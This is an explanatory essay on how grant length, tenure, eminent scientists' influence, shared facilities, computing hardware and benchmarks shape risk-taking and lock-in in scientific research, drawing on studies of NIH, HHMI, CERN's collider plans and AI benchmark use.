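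The deadline for publishing results that can support a renewal comes well before the grant ends. Suppose a researcher has to apply for renewal nine months before a three-year grant runs out, and journals take six months to accept a paper. To have a paper accepted before applying, the researcher has 21 months to do the research and write it up.

Some researchers take the risk anyway. In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, would almost certainly fail. NIH awarded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. He later wrote that without good results in time, the funding "would have come to an abrupt end". The method worked within four years, NIH renewed the grant, and Capecchi shared a Nobel prize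 in 2007. We know about this attempt because it succeeded, but Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH renewed riskier grants less often, which suggests that others failed.

### What does a three-year review do to a six-year project?

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects:

- The hard project has a 10% chance of producing a solution worth 100 after six years. It yields no papers before then.
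- The safe project yields 1.8 papers every three years, each worth 1, and the funder always renews it.

With six secure years, the hard project is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average and the safe one is worth 3.6. A researcher who cares only about the public benefit should choose the hard one.

Now suppose the funder reviews projects after three years and renews only 20% of those without papers. The hard project is now worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, so the same public-spirited researcher should switch to the safe one, even though the problem is no harder and a solution is just as valuable. If the reviews came every two years, the hard project would have to be renewed twice, and its value would fall to 0.4. Funding that lasts only months, like some fellowships in AI alignment, sets an even earlier deadline.

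If the funder uses the money it saves to replace each cancelled project with three years of safe work, that adds 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. The total is then 3.44, still slightly less than the 3.6 from choosing safe work in the first place.

The result is close, and a somewhat more generous funder would reverse it. The example also assumes that reviewers can't tell which projects without papers are promising, and that the researcher has no other money.

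### What happened when a funder tolerated early failure?

The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US nonprofit that funds biomedical research. Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists whom it supported with similar scientists who relied on NIH. In the period they studied, the two funders worked very differently:

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
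| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years, typically renewed at least once |
| First review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| If the review goes badly | Funding stops | Funding continues for two years while it winds down |
| What the money is for | A particular project | A scientist, who can change direction |

The study covered 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI chooses people who are already very successful, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields rather than with a random sample of biologists. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as highly cited papers, NIH funding and type of laboratory, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices. After dropping people with no good counterpart in the other group, they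 had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

| Type of paper | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the most cited 5% | +55% |
| Among the most cited 1% | +97% |
| Less successful than any the scientist had published before | +35% |

HHMI scientists also changed topics more and used newer keywords, so they seem to have explored more, with more great successes and more failures. The evidence about failures is weaker, though. The 35% figure comes from a simpler comparison of the two groups after appointment. On that kind of comparison, HHMI scientists also published about 26% more papers overall, which could account for most of the extra failures.

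For the first three years after appointment, the HHMI scientists published highly cited papers at about the same rate as the weighted comparison group. They pulled ahead only after four or five years. A panel judging them by their citations at year three would have seen no benefit from the programme.

The main doubt is that HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new and would have done it with NIH money too. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Adventurous scientists can't simply apply, because universities nominate the candidates, but adventurous students can choose to join HHMI laboratories.

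Even if HHMI did cause the difference, grant length may not be the reason. Its scientists also had more freedom, better feedback and generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The blog Nintil points out that R01 grants now run for about five years, not much shorter than HHMI's current seven. If length were all that mattered, the gap between the two funders should have narrowed.

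*Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* finds that NIH's grants to universities and other outside institutions produce more papers and citations per dollar, while its own laboratories produce more research that influences later clinical work. This fits the idea that the way research is funded affects what it produces, but the two groups differ in many ways besides how secure their funding is.

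### Would longer grants make researchers take more risks?

Giving out real grants of random lengths would be very expensive, so Myers and Tham asked 4,175 US professors to imagine receiving one. They randomly chose the amount of each grant, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five that included riskier projects, faster work and new directions.

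Longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking on average, but lengthening a grant from three years to about eight raised the share choosing riskier projects by roughly 10 percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. Those without tenure may face an earlier deadline from their university, such as a tenure committee that will want to see papers in year four of a six-year grant.

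By contrast, in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Veugelers and colleagues linked winning a European Research Council grant to riskier research among early-career applicants, but not among advanced ones. Perhaps a large, prestigious grant makes an early-career researcher's job more secure, which a hypothetical grant can't do. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grant length either.

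Myers and Tham expect realistic changes to grants to have small effects. Their example is a programme NIH introduced in 2015, whose grants are about 30% longer and somewhat smaller than usual. They estimate that moving a researcher onto one of these grants would change their chance of choosing any given strategy by about 1 percentage point.

In a second thought experiment, the professors were willing to give up only about $57,000 from a grant of roughly $780,000 for each extra year, so they did not seem desperate for time. If short grants were seriously holding them back, they might have been willing to give up more. But many expected to win other grants, people who have built a career on three-year projects may have little use for a ten-year one, and those who most wanted to make long attempts may already have left.

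The professors who valued extra time most tended to be more risk-averse. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants to encourage bold research might therefore attract more cautious applicants.

All of these findings rest on what professors said they would do. Only about 3% of those invited completed the survey, although their grants and publication records were similar to those of the professors who didn't. The money was also hypothetical, which made it easier to take risks.

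### Does tenure give people enough time?

Tenure removes the university's deadline, but tenured researchers behave only partly like HHMI scientists. Tripodi and colleagues found that researchers produce more novel work after tenure but fewer highly cited papers. Their most cited paper tends to come before tenure and their most novel one after it. HHMI scientists, by contrast, had more big successes.

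One possible reason is that laboratory heads still have to renew their grants. Tenured faculty may also have less reason to work hard, or more administration to do. They don't seem to have wasted their time on new topics, since their papers on those topics did better than their later papers on old ones.

It is also unclear whether tenure caused the shift towards novelty. Tripodi and colleagues compared tenured faculty with people from similar doctoral programmes who had moved to Europe, worked in US government laboratories or not received tenure. None of these groups showed the sharp change in publication rate that faculty showed around tenure. But novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

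Very few faculty stopped publishing altogether after tenure, so hardly anyone used it to spend five years on a problem that yielded no papers. Laboratory heads, however, can work on such a problem while their names appear on their students' papers. Five years is also a short time to judge a long attempt, and the HHMI scientists had only just begun to pull ahead by then.

### When does long funding fail?

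Long grants can also keep funding work that should stop. In the worked example, 90% of hard projects fail, and a funder that promises six years pays for all of them to the end. Suppose instead that reviewers at year three can recognise promising work without relying on papers. They renew 20% of the hard projects, including every one that will succeed, and the funder spends the savings on safe work. The total value is then 10 + 1.44 = 11.44, which is higher than with six secure years. Whether a review does harm depends on what evidence reviewers can assess and what they ask researchers to show.

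Stopping weak projects early can discourage researchers from trying risky ones, even when reviewers judge projects accurately. Manso, who co-wrote the HHMI study, had earlier modelled how to motivate exploration. In his model, a funder does better if it can promise not to drop researchers after poor early results, even when dropping them would by then be the sensible choice. Without that promise, researchers expect to lose their funding and don't start the risky project, so the funder has to accept wasting some money to get them to try.

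HHMI limited the waste by becoming stricter over time. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's recent publications helped predict the second decision but not the first. The two-year wind-down also gave scientists time to find other funding before they had to close their laboratories. It is uncertain whether this would work on a larger scale, because HHMI selects exceptional scientists and its reviews take up a lot of eminent researchers' time.

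The US National Cancer Institute is trying a new grant for risky projects that ordinary peer review might reject. The Cancer Letter's *NCI’s new “2+3” grants aim to reward high-risk research* (2026) reports that the institute will choose the projects from R01 applications. The name “2+3” suggests two years of funding followed by three more. If a review separates the two stages, reviewers will have to accept evidence other than papers for the awards to encourage long attempts.

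Longer grants also leave fewer openings for newcomers. Suppose a funder can support 120 laboratories at a time. Lengthening its grants from three years to six would cut the number it can award each year from 40 to 20. Britain may soon face this trade-off. According to Times Higher Education's *Science minister* (2026), the country's science minister wants the main public funder, UK Research and Innovation, to make "fewer, longer awards". Couch (2026), in *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, asks which researchers the funder's new plans will squeeze out.

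A funder can also make fewer awards without giving anyone more time. When NIH pays for a multi-year grant up front, for example, it spends several years' money at once. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers who won R01 grants fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. The success rate fell from 26% to 19% for researchers within ten years of their graduate degree, and from 27% to 20% for established ones. Up-front payment protects the winners from later budget cuts, but they still have to apply for renewal when the grant ends.

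## Do eminent scientists keep rival ideas out?

Established scientists sit on most of the panels that award grants, jobs and tenure. If they favour their own theories, a field could stay with a poor approach to its central problem for as long as they are in charge. The physicist Max Planck thought that scientists who reject a new truth seldom change their minds, and that a field normally accepts it only after they have died and younger scientists who learned it early have taken their place. Historians of science call this *Planck's principle*.

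Planck was partly describing his own experience. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a paper on plant physiology, recounts that his 1879 dissertation on thermodynamics made no impression on his teachers. Hermann von Helmholtz apparently never read it, and Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. But Helmholtz soon recognised the importance of the ideas behind it, so at least one of these senior physicists came to value them within his lifetime.

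### Do older scientists resist new theories?

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that researchers who tested the principle on scientific revolutions found little support for it. It cites Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) and Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995), among others. Hull's team studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution, published in 1859. Those who still had not accepted it after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had. But among the large majority who accepted it within the decade, older scientists were no slower to do so than younger ones.

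Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, found that age had a similarly weak effect on whether economic historians accepted statistical methods. Year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance.

Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of large moving plates, is a more surprising case. Peter Messeri studied the publications of 96 North American earth scientists. Those who accepted moving continents by 1963, when most geologists still rejected the idea, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who didn't. Younger scientists converted faster only after opinion began to shift in 1966. Supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and senior scientists have less to lose. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbooks in about a dozen years, much less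 than a generation.

These tests cover only theories that won, so a correct theory that senior scientists had suppressed wouldn't be in anyone's sample. Revolutions are also unusual. Scientists have a lot to lose by resisting a new theory once the evidence for it is overwhelming, but most scientific disputes are smaller and the evidence is less clear. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) suggests that in those disputes, a scientist's influence may matter more than their age.

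### What happens to a subfield when its star dies?

Azoulay and Graff Zivin, who also worked on the HHMI study, teamed up with Fons-Rosen to look for this influence in ordinary biomedical research. They identified 12,935 leading US life scientists by their funding, citations, patents, prizes and academy memberships. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. A death removes the star without making the subfield's problems any easier or harder, so it works as a natural experiment.

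Azoulay and colleagues built a subfield around each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. They used a PubMed tool to find the articles most similar to it in content. The tool compares titles, abstracts and keywords but does not use citations or co-authors, so it can find rivals who never cited the star. This gave 3,076 subfields, with an average of about 76 articles each at the time of the star's death.

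For comparison, the team found 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive. The matched papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and their lead scientists were close in age. Before the deaths, both groups of subfields followed similar trends.

Excluding the star's own papers, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group after the star died, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100, their papers would fall from 11 to about 9 and other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. The shift from co-authors to others grew over the following years, and NIH grants shifted the same way.

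Nearly all of the extra papers were ones that later attracted many citations:

| Long-run citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | +1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from newcomers to the subfield, who were usually experienced scientists rather than recent graduates. They worked on its mainstream questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers rose by 16% among those that didn't cite the star and by 8% among those that did, so the newcomers mostly weren't building on the star's work. A version of the CD index suggests that the new papers added to earlier approaches without replacing them.

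### Did the stars block outsiders?

Few of the stars held positions that would have let them turn down outsiders' papers or grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a prominent figure in the field. Consistent with this, the number of outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only about 4% after the death of a less cited one, an increase that could be due to chance.

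The researchers didn't ask outsiders why they had stayed away, so their conclusion depends on ruling out the alternative. Some outsiders may have expected the star to reach any good result first, which would be a sensible reason to work on something else even in a fair field.

The star's co-authors may have had more direct control after the death. Outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where few or none of the co-authors had recently served on NIH panels, but showed no clear rise where more of them had. Outsiders also seemed less likely to enter subfields whose members often worked together or relied on a narrow set of ideas. These comparisons are weaker than the main result, because chance didn't determine which stars had well-placed co-authors, and several of the differences are too uncertain to rely on.

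The newcomers wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of papers they would have written elsewhere, so their total output didn't rise. Nobody knows what those other subfields lost. The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young. The deaths of older stars made little difference, which doesn't fit Planck's picture of an ageing generation holding science back.

The team's 2015 working paper concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version is more cautious. It calls the effect on society ambiguous and warns against applying the findings to fields that need large, specialised equipment, where access rules probably favour insiders.

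The subfields in this study are much narrower than a field's central problem. One centres on how baker's yeast forms spores. The study is good evidence that a star can affect who works on a narrow topic and which ideas they bring to it, but it doesn't establish whether stars delay the resolution of a whole field's central problem.

### How could a false theory survive if scientists are only slightly biased?

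A field might protect a bad theory even if no single person has much influence. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field with two competing *paradigms*, or sets of shared assumptions, methods and example problems. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students who adopt their paradigm. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure, and slightly favours students who share their own paradigm.

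The result depends on four numbers:

- *a* is the chance that an unbiased judge would reject a candidate from the better paradigm.
- *b* is the chance that an unbiased judge would accept a candidate from the worse one.
- *e* is the strength of the bias. It raises or lowers *a* and *b* by that proportion, depending on which side the judge is on.
- *s* is the share of tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm.

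Averaged over the judges a candidate might get, the chances of tenure are

better paradigm: 1 − *a*(1 + *e* − 2*es*)

worse paradigm: *b*(1 + *e* − 2*es*).

The better paradigm gains ground only when its candidates do better than the others. This requires *s* to be above

*s*\* = ½ × [1 − (1 − *a* − *b*) / (*e*(*a* + *b*))].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unbiased judges would give tenure to 55% of candidates from the better paradigm and 50% from the worse one. Add a bias of 10%, and the chances of tenure become:

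| Tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm | Better-paradigm candidates who get tenure | Worse-paradigm candidates who get tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.4% | 54.0% |
| 23.7% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

If the better paradigm starts with less than 23.7% of the tenured scientists, it shrinks until it disappears. This happens even though its supporters do better work and are no more biased than anyone else, because most of them are judged by someone who supports the rival paradigm.

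Now suppose a new instrument makes the worse paradigm's mistakes easier to spot, so unbiased judges would accept only 40% of its candidates. The better paradigm then wins however few supporters it starts with. Akerlof and Michaillat call a field's ability to reject candidates from the worse paradigm its *power*. Without bias, low power only delays the better paradigm's eventual win, but with even a small bias it can prevent that win.

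Akerlof and Michaillat compare this to an experiment in which biologists put two species of flour beetle in a jar. The beetles ate eggs of both species but preferred the other species' eggs. One species always died out, but it wasn't always the one worse suited to living in flour.

A field can have low power because good tests don't exist. Copernicus published his Sun-centred model in 1543, but few astronomers accepted it until after 1609, when Galileo's telescopes revealed the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter. A field can also overestimate how good its tests are. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that researchers may confirm each other's findings only because they share methods, data and assumptions.

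Or good tests may exist but not affect who gets promoted. In 1961, the surgeon George Crile published figures suggesting that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than less invasive surgery. Surgeons still used it for 86% of breast cancer operations in 1968, and a randomised trial confirmed Crile's findings only in 1981. Trainees qualified by showing they could perform the operation, so evidence against it didn't keep anyone out of the profession.

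Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases because they fit the model, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it. The model's most doubtful assumption is that scientists never change paradigm after their training. Many scientists changed their minds about evolution and plate tectonics, and if enough people convert when they see better evidence, a false paradigm is much harder to sustain. The result still holds under some other changes to the model, such as having a committee decide on tenure instead of one person.

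### Did supporters of the amyloid hypothesis starve its rivals?

Alzheimer's disease is probably the best-known modern example of this accusation. In 1992, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. The genetic evidence was strong because some families with inherited early-onset Alzheimer's carry mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid. But for about two decades, drugs that targeted amyloid repeatedly failed in trials.

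In 2019, the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the health news outlet STAT that Alzheimer's researchers with other theories accused supporters of the amyloid hypothesis of using their influence over journals, grants and jobs to hold back alternatives. Some called these supporters a "cabal". Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but unsuccessful applicants in any field may blame the reviewers. Reviewers could also have favoured amyloid because it had the best evidence at the time.

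Critics also complained that supporters excused every failed trial by saying that doctors had treated patients too late or that the drug had removed too little amyloid. *Chasing the Ghost* similarly argues that sepsis researchers blame contradictory results on the design of the experiment instead of the theory. Such excuses are sometimes correct. Brain scans later showed that some participants in the early Alzheimer's trials had no amyloid build-up, so removing amyloid could hardly have helped them.

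Antibodies that clear most of the amyloid from the brain made better tests possible. In 2023, Christopher van Dyck and colleagues reported on a trial of one, lecanemab, in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, 27% less than the 1.66 points for those on a placebo. Scans showed brain swelling in about one in eight patients on the drug, though most of them had no symptoms from it. A second antibody, donanemab, also slowed decline.

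These results make it hard to argue that the field spent thirty years on a theory that was entirely wrong. But a difference of 0.45 points is small, and the treated patients still got worse. Amyloid may be only one part of the disease. If so, its supporters could have been right about its role and still have taken funding from researchers with correct ideas about other parts.

Rival ideas now get tested too. Most Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials target something other than amyloid, such as inflammation or the protein tau. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that one of these drugs, its diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two large trials.

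The medical dispute in 2026 is mainly about whether the antibodies help enough to justify their risks and cost, and whether earlier treatment would help more. The dispute about funding is harder to settle, because drug trials don't show which grant applications reviewers rejected twenty years ago, or why. Researchers would need the old applications and their scores to compare amyloid proposals with equally strong proposals on other theories.

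### Why let senior scientists judge at all?

Most challenges to a well-tested theory are wrong, and scientists who investigated all of them would have little time for anything else. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists have to dismiss some ideas as implausible without testing them, using judgement that they can't fully put into words. *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* recounts his example of Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that Venus began as a comet from Jupiter and caused events described in the Hebrew Bible. A spacecraft confirmed Velikovsky's prediction that Venus would be very hot, but astronomers were still right to reject his theory, since a planet can be hot for other reasons.

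Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping could also help a young field by letting researchers build on shared methods and assumptions instead of constantly arguing about them. The chance to lead a field might encourage people to take the risks needed to start one.

Suppose a field receives 105 challenges to its main theory, of which 5 are right. Senior reviewers reject 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 2 of the 5 right ones. They let through 13 challenges, of which 3 are right, so the share that is right rises from about 5% to 23%. This filtering is useful, but the field loses a great deal if one of the two right challenges they rejected held the answer to its central problem.

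A second funder could give the rejected ideas another chance. If its reviewers were as accurate as the first funder's but made their mistakes independently, they would approve about one of the two good ideas, along with nine more bad ones. If they had trained with the first reviewers and shared their assumptions, they would probably reject both good ideas again.

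## How do facilities, tools and benchmarks hold a field to one approach?

Even open-minded reviewers may have good reasons to fund a field's usual approach. Laboratories already own the machines for it and employ people who can run them, while a rival approach may need years of preparation before anyone can tell whether it works. *Lock-in* means staying with an approach because of past investment in it, even where another might be better.

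### Why does an approach get harder to leave?

Suppose several universities share an expensive microscope.

1. They can't get their money back. That alone is no reason to keep using the microscope, but the next experiment on it will cost much less than one on a rival instrument that nobody has built.
2. Students learn to run it. Some become laboratory heads and hire people with the same skills.
3. Researchers write software for its images, which may not work with another instrument.
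4. They can compare each new image with thousands of old ones. If a different instrument shows something new, they first have to check that the instrument didn't cause it.
5. Every user adds software, skills and images, so the microscope becomes more useful to the next user. Economists call this *increasing returns*.

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how increasing returns can leave everyone with the worse of two technologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A is worth 10 to its first user and 1 more to each later user, while method B is worth 6 to its first user and 2 more to each later one. The first researcher chooses A. The second would get 11 from A and 6 from B, so also chooses A, and so does everyone else. After ten users, A is worth 20 to the next person, but B would have been worth 26 if those ten had chosen it.

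A funder could have prevented this cheaply at the start. The first person to use B would have done worse than with A by 4 and the second by 2, and the third would have done equally well with either method. Once ten people use A, the next seven people to choose B would each do worse than with A, by a total of 56.

In Arthur's main version, people have different preferences and arrive in random order. If several people who prefer A happen to come first, A can become so useful that even people who naturally prefer B choose it.

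Real researchers don't know these numbers in advance, and many untried methods would never overtake the usual one. It is also hard to prove that a worse technology won by luck. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, but economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that a rival layout was better.

### Do colliders lock in particle physicists?

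The Standard Model is a very successful theory of the known particles and forces. The central problem for particle physicists is to find out what lies beyond it. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, the physicist Florencia Canelli (2026) points out that the theory can't account for dark matter or explain why the universe contains so little antimatter.

Particle physicists' best-known tool is the collider, which smashes particles together at very high energies. The most powerful is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at CERN. CERN approved it in 1994 and shut it down in June 2026 for four years of upgrades, according to Digital Journal's *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade* (2026). It should then run until 2041, 47 years after its approval.

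Physicists can publish collider results whatever they find. If they look for a new particle and see nothing, they can publish a limit, such as the lowest mass the particle could still have. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest LHC experiments, have each published more than a thousand papers, but physicists have not confirmed any fundamental particle outside the Standard Model. The limits add knowledge by ruling out theories, and they also allow people to build careers while the central problem stays open.

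A new type of collider would need an entirely new community of experts, but people who develop new kinds of accelerator or detector may have much less to publish. Arling, Burgman and colleagues (2025), in *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update*, report that this discourages young physicists from such work. Their survey covered 804 early-career researchers in Europe. Of these, 79% wanted another flagship collider, and 31% said that Europe's strategy affected whether they would stay in academia.

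*U.S. Higgs Factory Consortium Input to the 2025 update* (2025) reports that young American physicists supported CERN's next collider mainly because of its scientific potential and the need for a timely decision, but also mentioned career stability and funding. Having a career interest in the collider does not make them wrong to support it.

Politicians can still cancel a project after a field is locked into it. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after construction had begun. CERN completed the LHC, but Canelli says it had to cut roughly 800 permanent staff to absorb the cost.

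### Should CERN build the Future Circular Collider?

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a 91-kilometre ring under France and Switzerland. Its first machine, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons. CERN might later install a proton collider in the same tunnel. In May 2026, the CERN Council, which represents the member states, unanimously named the FCC-ee its preferred option. The Council aims to decide by 2028 whether to build it. The project would cost about €16 billion and could start running in the late 2040s, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). Someone who finishes a doctorate in 2026 at the age of 28 would then be about 50.

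Supporters of the FCC-ee want to use it to measure the Higgs boson much more precisely. Small deviations from the Standard Model's predictions could point to particles too heavy for the LHC to make. CERN (2026) says the FCC-ee would offer the broadest exploratory programme in fundamental physics and train thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians. A feasibility study has also shown that engineers could build it. Canelli thinks the American cancellation is a warning, because it fractured the country's long-term plans for particle physics and probably delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson by years.

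Critics doubt that the next collider's results would justify its cost. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued for years that theorists have no good reason to expect new particles within its reach, and that smaller projects could be a better use of the money. The measurements might agree with the Standard Model again. Germany, CERN's largest funder, has questioned whether the project is affordable. Money is already tight for existing experiments. Britain has withdrawn its support for an upgrade to LHCb, an LHC experiment, and the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi have joined scientists condemning the decision, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026).

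In *Regrouping for success*, CERN Council president Costas Fountas (2026) says that a draft EU budget includes €3 billion for the FCC and that private donors have pledged €860 million. Together, these would cover about a quarter of the cost. Some member states asked for more information before approving the project, so CERN will compare the options on paper. But the Council did not support developing alternatives in parallel, and its fallback is a reduced version of the FCC-ee.

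Lock-in can grow because engineers will spend the next two years improving one design, which will put it further ahead of its rivals by 2028 than it is now. Those rivals include straight colliders, muon colliders (muons are heavier relatives of electrons), and plasma acceleration, which could make accelerators much shorter. Physics World's *HALHF is going all in on plasma acceleration* (2026) reports an experimental milestone in plasma acceleration at a British test facility. If CERN builds the ring, already having the tunnel will also be a strong argument for putting the next collider in it.

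But CERN arrived at this design after physicists had submitted more than 260 written contributions to the strategy and openly debated the alternatives. Developing several designs would also cost more. Young physicists were less united than the Council. When Arling and colleagues asked which collider they preferred, 28% chose a circular electron–positron machine, 15% a muon collider, 14% a proton-type collider and 8% a linear electron–positron machine, while 23% had no strong opinion.

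It is much harder to show that colliders have kept the central problem open. Physicists have also looked for dark matter with underground detectors and telescopes, and those searches haven't identified it either, so the problem may just be very difficult.

### How can computer chips decide which ideas win?

A tool can favour one approach even if its makers never intended it for research. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

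Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many connections between simple units. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but large networks were impractical on the computers of the time. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor, or CPU, can follow complicated instructions, but it runs them mostly one at a time and must repeatedly fetch numbers from memory.

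Graphics processors, or GPUs, do many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed them for video games and films, and AI researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Until then, researchers had good practical reasons to work on something other than neural networks. Many preferred *symbolic AI*, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules, and the field's main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited it well. Someone with a three-year grant could get a symbolic program working but might never train a network large enough to show what neural networks could do. The evidence researchers had could therefore lead them to reject neural networks wrongly.

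Hooker worries that the same thing could happen to rivals of today's neural networks. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design chips for methods that already have customers. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to train *capsule networks*, which were meant to recognise objects better from different angles. These ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips designed for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models. Most use an architecture called the Transformer, which suits current chips, and researchers may neglect alternatives that could be better in the long run.

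We learned that hardware had held neural networks back only when better hardware arrived. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on other chips. Concentrating on ideas that run well on existing chips also helps researchers improve those ideas quickly.

### How concentrated are AI benchmarks?

Benchmarks are fixed tests that researchers use to score and rank methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components: a task, such as reading handwritten digits; a dataset with separate examples for training and testing; a score, such as the share of digits a program reads correctly; and a public leaderboard. Benchmarks also have increasing returns, because the more people use one, the more results there are to compare with, and the harder it is to publish without using it.

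In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how unevenly researchers use datasets in 133 machine-learning tasks, using a database of papers and the datasets they used. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, a task with four datasets that researchers use 28, 4, 4 and 4 times has a coefficient of 0.6, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020.

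Just twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses in the sample. Researchers also often borrowed datasets from other tasks. Only about 7% of papers on generating images used datasets made for that purpose. Language researchers borrowed much less, and the concentration of dataset use grew more slowly in their tasks.

Some concentration on shared datasets is useful. If every team chose its own test, nobody could tell whose method was better. Some datasets are also too expensive for most universities to make. Borrowing a dataset from another task can also be sensible if it suits the new one. But researchers may keep improving their results on a popular dataset after it has stopped being a good guide to the problem they want to solve.

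### Did benchmarks narrow AI research?

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarks sped up AI research and narrowed it. Until the late 1980s, American funders gave AI researchers large grants with little oversight. Researchers split into rival camps, their projects fell short of early promises, and funders cut back. The US defence research agency DARPA then made benchmarks the norm so it could measure what it was paying for.

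From 2012, *deep learning*, which uses neural networks with many layers, took over AI research. Benchmarks mostly rewarded accuracy, and researchers could reliably make deep learning more accurate by using more data and computing power. Other methods might be easier to explain or need less electricity, but these advantages didn't improve their scores. Several rival methods faded quickly around 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's conclusion that "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

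*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* argues that deep learning also made people rely even more on benchmark scores to judge systems, because they find it hard to understand how deep-learning systems work. Still, rival methods may have faded mainly because they worked less well, which any fair test would have shown.

### If benchmarks cause lock-in, why did AI progress so fast?

AI is the strongest counterexample to the idea that narrow measures hold a field back. Its researchers chased scores on a few tests, and the field made extraordinary progress. Koch and Peterson go further and say that AI's most dramatic advances came after researchers let outsiders set their goals, and largely because they did. The earlier period of free exploration ended in disappointment. Researchers in that period also had far weaker computers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to free exploration,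 but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that researchers always do best when funders leave them alone.

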